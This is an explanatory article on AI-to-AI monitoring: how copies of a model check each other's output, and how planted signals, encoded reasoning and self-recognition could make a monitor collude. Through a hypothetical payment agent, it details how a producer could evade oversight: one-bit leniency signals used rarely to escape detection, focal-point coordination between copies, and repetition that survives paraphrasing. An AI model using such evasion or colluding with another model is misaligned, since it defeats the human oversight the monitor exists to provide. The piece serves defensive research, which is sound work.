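# Planted signals, encoded reasoning and self-recognition in the monitoring of AI models

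## How one model checks another, and what can go wrong

AI companies now use language models to check the work of other language models. The clearest case is programming, where a language model called a coding agent reads files, writes code and issues commands on a computer, sometimes for hours. Any of those commands might delete a database or send private data to a stranger. Nobody has time to read everything the agent does, so the developer has a second model read the steps that could do damage and judge whether they look dangerous.

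The model being checked is the *producer*, and the model that reads its output is the *monitor*. The monitor scores each item for how suspicious or harmful it looks, say from 0 to 10, and the developer picks a threshold. The system flags items that score at or above the threshold and lets the rest through. Flagging may mean blocking a command or having a person review the item.

Monitors differ in what they can read. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and this *chain of thought* can reveal a plan that the action does not. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading it can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, monitors the coding agents its own staff use this way. The trade news site IT Brief Australia reported in March 2026 that the monitor reads the whole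 conversation, including the chain of thought, and that only the cases that look problematic go to people.

Anthropic took the opposite approach for its coding agent, Claude Code. The monitor described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. The engineers removed the agent's own prose because its justifications might sway the monitor. Anthropic acknowledges that this monitor will miss misbehavior that is evident only from the agent's reasoning.

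### Misses, false alarms and AUROC

Suppose a producer takes 1,000 actions in a day, and 10 of them are harmful. The developer sets the threshold at 7. Eight of the harmful actions score 7 or more and two score lower, so the *miss rate*, the share of harmful items that the monitor fails to flag, is 20%. Of the 990 harmless actions, 30 also score 7 or more, so the false-alarm rate is about 3%. Even at that low rate, 30 of the 38 flagged actions that a person has to review are harmless. Lowering the threshold to 5 catches one more harmful action but adds 69 false alarms.

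| Threshold | Harmful actions flagged (of 10) | Miss rate | Harmless actions flagged (of 990) | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | 20% | 30 | 3% |
| 5 | 9 | 10% | 99 | 10% |

Because harm is rare and attention is limited, researchers often start by limiting false alarms. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026), a study of monitors for groups of AI agents, first sets the maximum share of innocent episodes that may raise an alarm, then chooses a threshold that stays within that limit. The threshold then determines the miss rate.

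A monitor's miss rate changes with the threshold, so two monitors are hard to compare. *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids this problem by measuring the chance that a monitor ranks a random bad item as worse than a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Who Else Is In?* (2026), which tests monitors on groups of agents that include schemers, uses it as the probability that a schemer outscores an ordinary agent.

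In the example there are 10 × 990 = 9,900 ways to pair a harmful action with a harmless one. Suppose the eight top-scoring harmful actions each outscore 980 harmless ones, the ninth outscores 925, and the tenth, which the monitor badly misjudged, outscores only 640. Then (8 × 980) + 925 + 640 = 9,405 pairs are in the right order, which is 0.95 of the total.

AUROC measures only the order of scores, so a developer who looks at AUROC alone can overlook a monitor's leniency. If the monitor lowers every score by two points while the threshold stays at 5, the order doesn't change and the AUROC is still 0.95. But only the actions that used to score 7 or more now reach the threshold, so the miss rate doubles from 10% to 20%.

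Anthropic's engineers published figures for the Claude Code monitor, which works in two stages. The first is a quick filter instructed to err on the side of blocking. It missed 6.6% of a set of dangerous actions from real sessions and raised false alarms on 8.5% of ordinary traffic. The second stage reviews the flagged actions more slowly. With both stages running, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%, though the second figure is rough because the set held only 52 dangerous actions. OpenAI also accepted fewer catches from its automatic code reviewer in exchange for fewer false alarms, reasoning that people bypass a tool that is noisy or slow.

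### Why a model ends up checking its own work

Developers often monitor a model with that same model, a copy of it, or a closely related one, though they could use a model from a rival company.

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, gives some idea of how common this is. A programmer there submits a change as a "pull request", and a reviewer comments on it before it is added. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, searched public records from January 2024 to April 2026 and found 248,641 AI-written pull requests with at least one AI review. In 208,145 of them, the same product had written and reviewed the code. About four-fifths of those were Copilot reviewing Copilot. This shows that products routinely review their own code, but not how often a model reviews itself, because one product may run several models and two products may share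 one. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb also could not tell whether a person had looked at the code as well. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) partly addresses that question. It found that AI agents were the only reviewers in 59% of agent-written pull requests in popular projects that had any recorded review.

One reason to have a model check its own work is convenience. Once an agent has written a patch, the easiest monitor to build is a follow-up question asking it whether the patch is safe to merge. This can also save computation, as Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Attribution Bias*, because a monitor sharing the agent's conversation can reuse the stored computation from it (the "KV cache"), whereas a different model would have to process the whole conversation from the beginning.

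The monitor's ability also matters. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitor that OpenAI built for its coding agent Codex, and reports that in tests stronger models were better both at spotting risk and at working out what the user wanted. If a developer's best model produces the work, the only equally strong monitor the developer has is another copy of that model. OpenAI went further with its code reviewer and trained it as part of the coding models themselves.

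The alternative is to ask a human. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work through coding sessions, and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the monitor stopped 89%. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were probably more careless than usual because they worked in a practice environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. Still, the monitor blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that the monitor had let through, and the set-up alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

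Much therefore depends on the monitor's decisions. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative count for Codex. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can do limited damage. The other 720 go to the monitor, which approves 713 and refuses 7. In 4 of those 7 cases the agent finds a safer route, and a person hears about the other 3.

All of this assumes that a monitor will report the problems it notices. That assumption needs justification when the monitor is a copy of the producer. If the producer were hiding a goal from its developers, which researchers call *scheming*, the copy would presumably have the same goal and a reason to keep quiet. It would also know the producer's habits better than any other reader could. Anthropic's engineers wrote that they do not currently see models pursuing goals of their own in practice, though they test each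 new model for it. Trębacz and colleagues say that nobody should treat their monitor as protection against scheming. They worry that a producer could write an innocent-looking request, or do harm inside the sandbox, where the monitor never looks. A monitor that cooperated with the producer would be a further problem.

### Inability, bias and collusion

A monitor might give 3 out of 10 to a command that copies customer records to an outside server, and it could arrive at that score in more than one way.

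The monitor may be unable to recognize the harm, for example because the server's address looks like an internal one. A copy of the producer is a poor monitor in this case, since it will probably misunderstand whatever the producer misunderstood. Using another strong model helps less than one might hope, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable.

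Inability also includes misjudging context. In most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined, the Claude Code monitor had identified the danger, such as a command that overwrites a project's shared history, but had wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. These misses were mistakes rather than cover-ups, though someone reading the monitor's reasoning might suspect a cover-up because it names the danger and then allows the command.

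With bias, the monitor can recognise the harm, but something irrelevant shifts its score, such as the wording of the question, the position of the text, or a conversation that presents the action as the monitor's own. Khullar and colleagues studied the last of these. The shift serves no aim and involves no conspiracy, as when a teacher marks neat handwriting more generously.

*Collusion* means that the monitor withholds a warning it could have given, because of which model produced the output or because of a signal in the output. For example, the monitor detects that a model is sending customer records outside the company but still gives the output a low suspicion score of 3.

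Inability, bias and collusion look identical in the log: each appears as a harmful action with a score of 3 and no flag. All three count equally toward the miss rate. A developer can check for inability by showing the monitor the same command in a fresh conversation, with no hint of where it came from. If the score jumps to 9, the monitor was able to detect the harm. Telling bias from collusion is harder, because in both the score falls for reasons unrelated to the harm. They differ in whether the monitor had recognized the harm when it gave the low score. Khullar and colleagues found failures that resemble collusion in models they consider very unlikely to be scheming, and they warn that such a failure may not be decisive evidence of scheming.

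It is worth finding out whether a monitor failed through inability or collusion, because the two need different remedies. A more capable monitor is the obvious remedy for inability, but it could make collusion worse if the most capable monitor available is a copy of the model it is checking.

### The prisoners and the warden

The problem of passing a secret past a guard is older than AI monitoring. In 1984 Gustavus Simmons, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, described it using two accomplices who sit in separate cells and want to plan an escape. The warden lets them write to each other, but his own men carry the letters and he reads every word. He also hopes to fool the prisoners with forgeries, so they insist on a way to prove that a letter is genuine. Because he would stop the letters if he saw one in cipher, they need *steganography*, which means hiding a message so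 that an observer does not notice there is one. A crude method would be to write about the weather, with each sentence standing for 1 if it has an odd number of words and 0 if it has an even number. Simmons's own method hid the secret in the proof that a letter is genuine. He later explained in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that the prisoners can use some of the bits that authenticate a letter to carry the secret, which weakens the authentication but leaves the visible message unchanged. With ten bits of authentication, for example, four might carry the secret, leaving six to authenticate the letter. He added that, under quite reasonable conditions, detecting that the channel exists can be made as hard as breaking the underlying cipher.

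An AI monitor checks the output of another model, the producer, and may be a copy of it. The producer may plant a signal in its output to change the monitor's verdict. It may reason in a code, so that the monitor cannot recover the content of the written steps that led to the answer. Or the producer may do nothing unusual, and the monitor may judge the text too leniently because it recognises the text as its own.

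## Three definitions and the questions that separate them

A company has an AI agent that pays its suppliers. One supplier sends two invoices for the same delivery, numbers 287 and 311, each for £4,800. The agent pays invoice 287, and a week later it decides to pay invoice 311 too, although the company does not owe the money. A copy of the agent reviews every payment before the bank sends it. The copy sees the payment and the reasoning the agent wrote beforehand, but not the delivery notes, so only the reasoning can reveal that the company is paying twice. The copy scores each payment out of 10 for suspicion, and the company stops any that scores 5 or more. The copy gives this payment a 2, so the bank sends it.

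A planted signal could explain the miss. Suppose training rewarded the agent for clearing invoices, and the quickest way to clear one is to pay it. The agent writes plainly in its reasoning that the company has already paid for this delivery. It then ends with an odd phrase it would not otherwise use, and the copy treats it as a request to let the payment through. Without the phrase, the copy would have given the payment a 9.

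Encoded reasoning could also explain it. In this case, the agent's working looks like a routine check of the supplier's address and tax number, but its choice of words encodes a second set of steps. The agent settled on this code earlier in the session, in messages that the copy never saw. In code, it notes that invoice 311 is a duplicate and adds up what the supplier has received this month, finding that another £4,800 would bring the total from £14,900 to £19,700. The finance department looks into any supplier who receives more than £20,000 in a month, so the agent concludes that it can pay without anyone noticing. It needed the sum to reach that conclusion. The copy sees only the routine check and finds nothing wrong with it.

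With input-feature collusion, the agent has no plan. It writes that both invoices list the same delivery, then wrongly reasons that the company owes both amounts because the supplier issued two invoices. The copy spots the error but withholds the warning because it recognises its own model's writing from the sentence structure and the order of the checks. If another model had written the same reasoning in its own style, the copy would have given the payment an 8.

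### Signals and cues

The odd phrase is meant to get a response from the copy, whereas the familiar prose only reveals information. Biologists draw a similar distinction for animals. *Animal Signals* (Maynard-Smith and Harper, 2003) defines a signal as an act or structure that changes the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of that effect, and works because the receiver's response also evolved.

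In *John Maynard Smith's notion of animal signals* (2005), the philosopher Ulrich Stegmann explains what each condition is for. A hare that runs so fast that the fox gives up has changed the fox's behaviour to its own advantage, but nobody would say it had signalled anything. Its speed probably evolved for outrunning foxes rather than for persuading them to stop. The last condition excludes effects achieved by force. A stag that shoves its rival backwards has not sent a signal, but one that roars until its rival retreats has, because the retreat depends on how the rival's ears and brain evolved to respond. Stegmann doubts that this example shows the condition is needed, since a rival that keeps pushing while it slides backwards has not changed its behaviour.

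A cue is something that informs a receiver although it did not evolve to do so. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* (Smit, 2016) gives a predator's height as an example. Other animals may have evolved to flee from tall predators, but predators did not evolve their height to warn them.

The odd phrase in the bookkeeping agent's note corresponds to a signal, because the agent adds it for its effect on the copy. The agent's prose style corresponds to a cue, because the agent would have written the same way if nobody had been reviewing its work. Encoded reasoning fits neither category well, since the agent writes the coded steps for its own use. For the monitor, the closest comparison is a stick insect that a bird mistakes for a twig. Maynard-Smith and Harper do not count camouflage as a signal, because a predator cannot evolve a response to something it cannot detect.

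The analogy is imperfect in several ways. Evolution works on populations over generations, whereas training adjusts the numbers inside a single network until its outputs score better. A language model might also produce a new phrase during a conversation, without any earlier selection for it. Animal signals tend to last only if they benefit both sender and receiver, because receivers that are harmed by responding are at a disadvantage. A monitor that responds to a harmful signal faces no such pressure unless its developer notices and retrains it.

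Animal signals and planted signals also differ in how they can begin. Smit considers it unlikely that an animal signal could arise from nothing, because sender and receiver would need matching mutations at the same time. Animal signals usually develop from cues. A dog bares its teeth before it bites, other dogs come to read the bared teeth as a warning, and baring the teeth then evolves into a threat in its own right. When a model reviews its own copy, one round of training changes the producer and the monitor together, which largely removes the obstacle of matching mutations. A planted signal might therefore arise between copies more easily than the biology would suggest.

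A cue can also turn into a signal in artificial agents. *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication* (Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues, 2023) simulated pairs of simple robots, a sender and a receiver, on a circular track with five feeding sites, only one of which had food. Only the sender could detect the food, and the receiver could pick up the sender's signal only when both were in a shared nest. The researchers bred 40 populations of 1,000 pairs for 25,000 generations, favouring pairs whose receiver spent more time at the food.

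Bernard and colleagues had expected senders to vary the strength of the signal with the food's location, but the senders hardly did so. In most populations, receivers relied on when the signal began, which depended on when the sender got back to the nest, and senders got back sooner when the food was close. When the researchers shifted that timing, performance fell in 38 of the 40 populations. Without communication, receivers never spent more than about a fifth of their time at the food. Populations passed that level, on average, 1.4 generations after the timing began to vary with the food's location. The researchers conclude that the arrival time started as an incidental cue, which selection then developed into a means of communication.

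In the same way, a phrase that a monitor happened to recognise could become a planted signal if the monitor responded with leniency and training rewarded the producer for it. The experiment makes this possibility credible but doesn't show how likely it is, because the robots had far simpler networks than a language model and the researchers bred them rather than training them.

### The three definitions

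Each definition has to settle who makes the feature, who reads it, what it conveys, and whether its maker produced it for that effect.

A *planted signal* is a feature that the producer puts into its output to change the monitor's verdict by conveying a request for leniency. This request distinguishes it from an ordinary lie. If the bookkeeping agent had written that the finance director approved the second payment, it would have given the copy false evidence, which could fool a monitor that was doing its best. The odd phrase contains no evidence about the payment, so it can work only on a monitor that cooperates.

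*Encoded reasoning* is written reasoning whose working steps a reader without the code cannot recover. The producer writes the steps and reads them back because they help it reach its answer. Hiding them from the monitor may be a further aim, as with the bookkeeping agent, or only a side effect.

*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) describes encoded reasoning as using a scheme, beyond the normal meaning of the prose, that the model has learned to read and write. For example, harmless-looking words might stand for arithmetic operations, or spacing and punctuation might stand for digits. The reasoning is also *load-bearing*, which means that removing or altering it changes the answer.

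Liu and colleagues separate encoded reasoning from two other conditions in which the visible text misleads a reader. In post-hoc reasoning, the model settles on its answer before or early in the written reasoning and does not need the text to reach it. The bookkeeping agent would be doing this if it decided to pay before writing the address check. In internalised reasoning, the model does the work inside its network without expressing it in the text, as the agent would if it added up the month's payments while writing only about the address. Neither text contains a code, so nobody could recover the sum by decoding what the agent wrote.

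Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that strange wording can be a harmless by-product of training, while text with hidden content can look entirely normal. They therefore propose to measure how much more useful a text is to a reader who knows the code than to one who doesn't, a quantity they call the steganographic gap. They describe encoded reasoning as related to, but distinct from, one model hiding a message for another to decode.

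*Input-feature collusion* is collusion triggered by a feature that the output would have had anyway, such as the producer's style. The monitor infers who wrote the output from this feature, but the producer did not include it for that purpose. The bookkeeping case counts as collusion rather than bias because the copy spotted the error and then withheld the warning.

Text can carry traces of the model that wrote it even if nobody put them there deliberately. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models predict the next word more confidently when reading their own text than when reading other models' text, even if the researchers have told every model to write like a pirate. It is less certain whether a monitor can use such traces. According to *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), the evidence on whether models can recognise their own text is contested. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*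 (2026), several models did well when they could compare two texts, but most came closer to guessing when they saw only one, as a monitor usually does.

A 2026 paper on untrusted monitoring, where the monitoring model might itself be scheming, also distinguishes passive self-recognition from hidden signals. The monitor and the model it watches may have agreed on these signals beforehand or found them independently.

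### Three questions to ask about a miss

Three questions help a developer to find out which of these problems let the £4,800 payment through.

Would an honest monitor also miss the problem? An honest monitor has the same ability as the actual monitor but no access to private codes, and it reports every problem it recognises, regardless of who wrote the text or what requests it contains.

Would the miss still happen if the producer were not trying to hide anything? Such a producer may still make mistakes and may still make this payment.

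Would the monitor still miss the same thing if the agent's working were reworded? To test this, someone other than the producer or the monitor rewords the working, keeping its ordinary meaning, and gives the monitor the new version.

| | Honest monitor | Producer not hiding anything | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted signal | No. The working reveals the duplicate, and the monitor ignores the phrase. | No. The agent has no reason to add the phrase. | Usually not. The phrase disappears, though a signal carried by the meaning could remain. |
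| Encoded reasoning | Yes. Only the coded steps mention the duplicate, and the monitor cannot read them. | No, in this case. The agent would write the steps in plain words. | Yes. The new version is still an address check and still leaves out the duplicate. |
| Input-feature collusion | No. The monitor may recognise the prose, but it reports the error. | Yes. The agent was not hiding anything to begin with. | Often not. New wording removes much of the style, though the agent's approach to the task may still be recognisable. |

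Of the three, only encoded reasoning gets past an honest monitor. If a company replaced the copy with a trustworthy reviewer of equal ability, the new reviewer would catch the duplicate in the other two cases, but with encoded reasoning it would read the same address check and approve the same payment.

This depends on the monitor not knowing the code. If the monitor is a copy of the producer and the producer learned the code in training, the copy learned it too and may be able to read it. An honest copy would then decode the steps and report the duplicate payment. If a copy that can read the code lets the payment through anyway, the miss involves collusion as well as encoded reasoning. The bookkeeping example avoids this complication because the agent settled on its code in messages that the copy never saw.

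Input-feature collusion is the only one of the three that needs no effort from the producer. Inspecting the agent for bad intentions would find none, because only the copy is being lenient. The question about the producer is therefore the best way to separate a planted signal from input-feature collusion, since the other two questions tend to have the same answers for both. It is also the hardest to answer in practice, because a developer cannot rely on the producer to answer honestly. One rough substitute is to take working that the agent wrote for a correct payment and have a person insert the error. If the copy is still lenient, the agent cannot have caused this by writing something to excuse that particular error, because it did not know about it. It might, however, have a habit of adding the phrase to everything.

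Encoded reasoning does not always involve concealment. Training might leave a model with a private shorthand that it uses for every task, including those where it has nothing to hide. The monitor's failure would then persist even if the model's aims changed. Even so, encoded reasoning requires the model to write in a special way, whereas input-feature collusion can arise from its normal writing.

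The answers about rewording depend on who receives the new version. If only the monitor gets it, the bookkeeping agent keeps its original working, including the code, and pays the invoice as before. If the agent also has to continue from the reworded text, it loses the coded sum and can no longer tell that £19,700 is under the limit. One of Liu and colleagues' tests uses this effect by checking whether a model's answer becomes less likely after a paraphrase. However, Anwar and colleagues note that some hidden content can survive paraphrasing.

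### Is intention the wrong test for a model?

The definition of a planted signal includes the words "in order to", which seem to imply that the producer has an intention. Many researchers think it is a mistake to assume that.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes and rarely considered more mundane explanations. The psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting his signs. In the early twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans had convinced crowds that he could do arithmetic by stamping his hoof, but his trainer, too, was unknowingly cueing his responses by breathing out. Summerfield and colleagues worry that AI researchers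 are repeating these errors, and they ask for proper control conditions and less language that attributes minds to models without good reason.

In Maynard Smith and Harper's terms, the trainer's breath was a cue, because the horse used it but the trainer did not breathe out for that purpose. Someone who saw a copy of an agent approve payments containing an odd phrase could make the opposite mistake and infer a conspiracy when the agent merely had a verbal habit.

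*AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, leaves out intention and defines deception by its effects. It counts an AI system's behaviour as deceptive if it leads others to false beliefs and to actions that benefit the system, whatever is going on inside the system. That makes sense for cataloguing risks, but a definition based on effects alone would not separate a planted signal from input-feature collusion, because in both cases a feature of the agent's text leads the copy to approve a bad payment.

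A scale of deception from animal research offers a way to keep them apart. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) borrows this scale, which runs from passive forms, such as camouflage, to tactical ones. The bookkeeping agent does not choose to have a recognisable style, much as an animal cannot stop being camouflaged.

An observer can also infer the wrong cause from an effect. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) imagines a system that tosses two coins. The first determines whether it trades on inside information, and the second determines whether it admits doing so. A quarter of the time, the system trades and conceals the trade. This looks like deceit, but the second coin would have landed the same way whatever the user believed, so the system did not choose concealment for its effect on the user.

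The example suggests replying to the objection that "produced for that effect" can be a claim about causes, which an experiment can test without deciding whether a model has beliefs or desires. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a definition of this kind. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for it, had that other action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to collect the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway. But he would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

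The same test works for the odd phrase. The developer arranges for the payment to pass review whether or not the phrase is there, and makes sure the agent has this information. If the phrase disappears, the agent had been adding it to get past the review. If it stays, it is more likely a habit.

Shkolnikov suggests two refinements. The first is to check whether the behaviour appears where it brings an advantage. A phrase that appears mostly on wrong payments is more suspicious than one that appears equally often on correct ones, where the agent gains nothing from leniency. The second is to look beyond a single output, because language models usually choose each word partly at random from a list of scored candidates. One odd phrase may therefore be an unlikely draw, and the scores show whether it was.

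The test by Ward and colleagues is weak here because it relies on the agent adapting when circumstances change. They prove that the behavioural version of their definition matches the version based on the agent's own view of the world only if the agent is "robustly optimal", meaning roughly that it still chooses the best action under altered conditions. Language models do not always adapt this way. Suppose a lenient reviewer approved more payments during training when the phrase was present, and the agent earned a reward for each approval. The agent might keep adding the phrase even after learning that nobody will review the payment, and the test would then classify the phrase as a habit.

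Maynard-Smith and Harper's definition gives the better answer here because it depends on a signal's history. The phrase exists because of its past effect on a reviewer, just as a stag's roar exists because of its past effect on rivals. For monitoring, the phrase therefore belongs with planted signals, and "produced for that effect" has to cover both an agent that adjusts the phrase to its effect now and an agent whose training preserved the phrase because of that effect. To check the second possibility directly, a developer would have to repeat the training with a reviewer that ignores the phrase and see whether the phrase still appears, which would be expensive for a large model.

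Neither reading requires the agent to have thought of the strategy itself. Shkolnikov argues that a model can carry out a deceptive plan that came from its instructions or training data, and that researchers should not treat this as evidence that the model developed the plan independently. The plan's origin matters a great deal to anyone asking whether models scheme, but makes little difference to the definition of a planted signal. If an employee had told the bookkeeping agent to add the phrase so that the copy would approve the payment, the phrase would still be a planted signal, and an honest monitor would still ignore it.

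## Signals planted for the monitor

The odd phrase in the bookkeeping agent's note gets invoice 311 paid only if several conditions hold at once. The agent must be trying to get the payment through. The copy must look for the phrase, interpret it as intended and comply. Both must also behave normally the rest of the time, or somebody will notice. Anyone who suspects a planted signal has to show that each condition is plausible, and some are harder to meet than they look.

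### What has to be in place

The producer has to want the payment to pass and also know that the monitor would object. An agent that has misread the invoices can't mark its mistake for lenient treatment, because it doesn't know it has made one. An agent acting from a trained habit is a partial exception, since it may add the phrase without working anything out.

The two models then need a shared understanding that this phrase is a request for leniency. They may have agreed on it in earlier messages, or both may have learned it from the same training. A developer who starts every monitor in a fresh conversation rules out the earlier messages but not the shared training.

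Without any contact, they would have to arrive at the same phrase separately. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described how people manage this. He had asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if the two had no plan and couldn't get in touch. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Each had looked for the answer the other person would expect, which economists call a focal point, or Schelling point.

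Copies of a model can look for a focal point by each asking itself what it would choose, but they may still choose differently because a model picks its words partly at random and the producer and the monitor have different instructions. Suppose a copy would choose one phrase 60% of the time and each of eight others 5% of the time. Two copies choosing independently would agree with probability 0.6² + 8 × 0.05² = 0.38. If twenty phrases were equally likely, the probability would be 20 × 0.05² = 0.05. In a July 2025 test, isolated copies of a model only sometimes managed to coordinate against a check.

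The monitor could raise the odds by accepting any of the nine phrases, but this would also produce more false matches. If each phrase turns up by chance in 1% of ordinary notes, about 9% of ordinary notes would contain at least one, and the monitor would excuse mistakes nobody had asked it to excuse. A strong focal point is also easier for a developer to discover than a secret agreement. If a copy picks the phrase 60% of the time, a developer who asks a few more copies the same question will probably hear it too, provided the copies answer honestly.

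Finally, the monitor has to comply, either because it shares the producer's aim or because training made it lenient towards the phrase. The producer can't be sure of this in advance. Suppose an honest monitor would certainly catch the duplicate payment, and the agent would lose nine times as much by being caught as it would gain from the payment. The attempt is then worthwhile only if the agent is more than 90% sure that the copy will cooperate, and a 38% chance of having picked the same phrase is far too low. This calculation doesn't apply to an agent acting from trained habit, because it isn't comparing gains and losses.

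### Why one bit is enough

A planted signal can be tiny because the monitor can already work out that the company is paying twice. The signal only has to indicate whether to score this item as usual or let it through. That takes one bit, which the presence or absence of a single phrase can supply. The coded working in the encoded-reasoning case had to carry far more information.

The producer can also use the signal only on the few occasions that matter. Suppose a developer tests the monitor on 1,000 harmful actions, and an honest monitor would miss 200 of them. The producer marks five of the remaining 800, and the monitor lets those through as well, which raises the miss rate from 20% to 20.5%. Chance alone would shift the count by a dozen or so from one set of 1,000 to the next, so nobody would notice five more misses. Even if the five marked actions drop from the top of the ranking to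 the bottom, the AUROC falls by at most 0.005, because they make up only 0.5% of the harmful items.

The test would often show no change. Developers commonly test monitors on harmful actions that people or other models wrote, and none of those would contain the phrase. The monitor's good score would be accurate for those actions, but it would be weak evidence of how the monitor treats the five payments that the producer cares about.

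### Detection needs a known kind of innocence

A monitor that complies with a planted signal is like the second prisoner in Simmons's prison story, leaving the developer as the warden. The theory of steganography deals with what such a warden can detect.

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as telling two probability distributions apart. One describes innocent texts, C, and the other describes texts that carry a message, S. He measures the security of a scheme by the relative entropy between them, which is a sum over all possible texts x:

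D(C‖S) = Σ P_C(x) · log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)]

The sum is zero when the two distributions are identical, in which case reading the text can't help the warden. A scheme is ε-secure if the sum is at most ε. For such a scheme, Pinsker's inequality implies that the share of message-carrying texts any detector catches can exceed its false-alarm rate by no more than about √(0.35ε).

To apply this to the bookkeeping agent, suppose the phrase appears by chance in 1% of an honest agent's notes, and in 2% of the notes of an agent that also uses it as a signal. If the phrase is the only difference, the divergence per note is

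0.01 × log₂(0.01/0.02) + 0.99 × log₂(0.99/0.98) ≈ 0.0045 bits.

That adds up to 0.045 bits over ten independent notes, so no detector's catch rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than about 12.5 percentage points. A detector that raises the alarm if the phrase appears at all catches 18% of signalling agents and wrongly accuses 10% of honest ones. Detection is much more accurate with 1,000 notes, in which an honest agent uses the phrase about 10 times and a signalling agent about 20 times. A developer who raises the alarm at 15 uses catches roughly 90% of signalling agents and wrongly accuses about 8% of honest ones.

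Rare signals are therefore hard to detect in a few notes and easier to detect in many. But the developer in this example knows which phrase to count and that honest agents use it in 1% of notes. If honest agents on this task actually used it in 2%, a count of 20 would not be evidence of signaling.

*Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, 2009) sets a weaker and more practical standard than Cachin's. Cachin's limit holds even against a warden with unlimited computing power, whereas this standard only requires that no warden with realistic resources can tell hidden messages from innocent text. The paper defines this through a game in which the warden chooses messages and gives them to one of two machines. One machine uses a secret key to hide the messages in text, and the other ignores them and returns innocent text of the same length. The warden knows how the scheme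 works and everything about innocent communication, but not the key or which machine he has. The scheme is secure if he is almost equally likely to say "hidden messages" with either machine.

Hopper and colleagues also use a more realistic model of innocent communication. They point out that Cachin's construction assumes all orderings of the innocent texts are equally likely, which is seldom true of real communication. For example, computers number the packets of data they send each other, and a sender whose packets all had odd numbers would look very suspicious even if each packet was normal. Hopper and colleagues therefore assign probabilities to whole sequences, so that what counts as innocent depends on what came before. The items in a sequence can be texts, actions such as accessing a hard drive, or timings such as an extra half-second pause between the words of a speech. A developer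 who checks only an agent's prose could therefore miss a signal in the order of its commands.

The paper proves that secure steganography is possible exactly when two conditions hold. First, one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, must exist, and most cryptographers believe they do. Second, the sender must be able to produce samples of innocent communication, which a language model can do by default because it writes ordinary text.

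The theory thus gives a developer little reassurance, and it is hard to apply. Under both definitions, "hidden" means close to a known distribution of innocent text. Hopper and colleagues assume that the warden knows this distribution, which is the worst case for the prisoners, but a real developer doesn't know it. Anwar and colleagues observe that building one for a model's reasoning is circular, because the developer must first sort innocent examples from the rest, which is the detector's job. Borrowing examples from another model may not work, because normal reasoning differs a good deal between models and training procedures. People could write the examples instead, but a detector built on those would mostly pick up the difference between people and machines. The prisoners can manage without knowing the distribution of innocent text, using a scheme that Cachin describes.

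### Rewording a one-bit signal

A developer can also try to remove a signal without finding it. Hopper and colleagues recount that postal censors in the Second World War sometimes deleted innocent-looking sentences at random in case they carried a message. A developer can similarly have another model reword the producer's text before the monitor reads it.

Information theory puts a number on the damage. Treat the signal as a bit, 1 if the producer asks for leniency and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose that rewording flips the bit with probability p. The capacity, meaning the most information that can reliably get through per use, is

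1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H(p) measures how uncertain the monitor is about whether a flip has happened. At p = 0.1, it is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15 ≈ 0.47 bits, which leaves 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

| Chance that rewording flips the bit | H(p) | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

When rewording flips each bit with probability p = 0.5, the monitor can only guess the original bit. Above 0.5 the capacity rises again, because the monitor can recover a bit that is nearly always flipped by reversing it. The loss of signal therefore depends more on how random the flips are than on how much of the text is reworded.

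The capacity figures in the middle rows overstate the protection, because capacity describes how much the two models could communicate over many uses, and a producer trying to get one payment through needs to send only one bit. At p = 0.1 almost half the capacity is gone, yet the copy still reads the request correctly nine times out of ten. If the producer plants the same bit in three separate places and the copy goes with the majority, the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, assuming the flips are independent. Repetition doesn't help at p = 0.5, so a developer has to get p close to 0.5 before a one-bit signal becomes useless.

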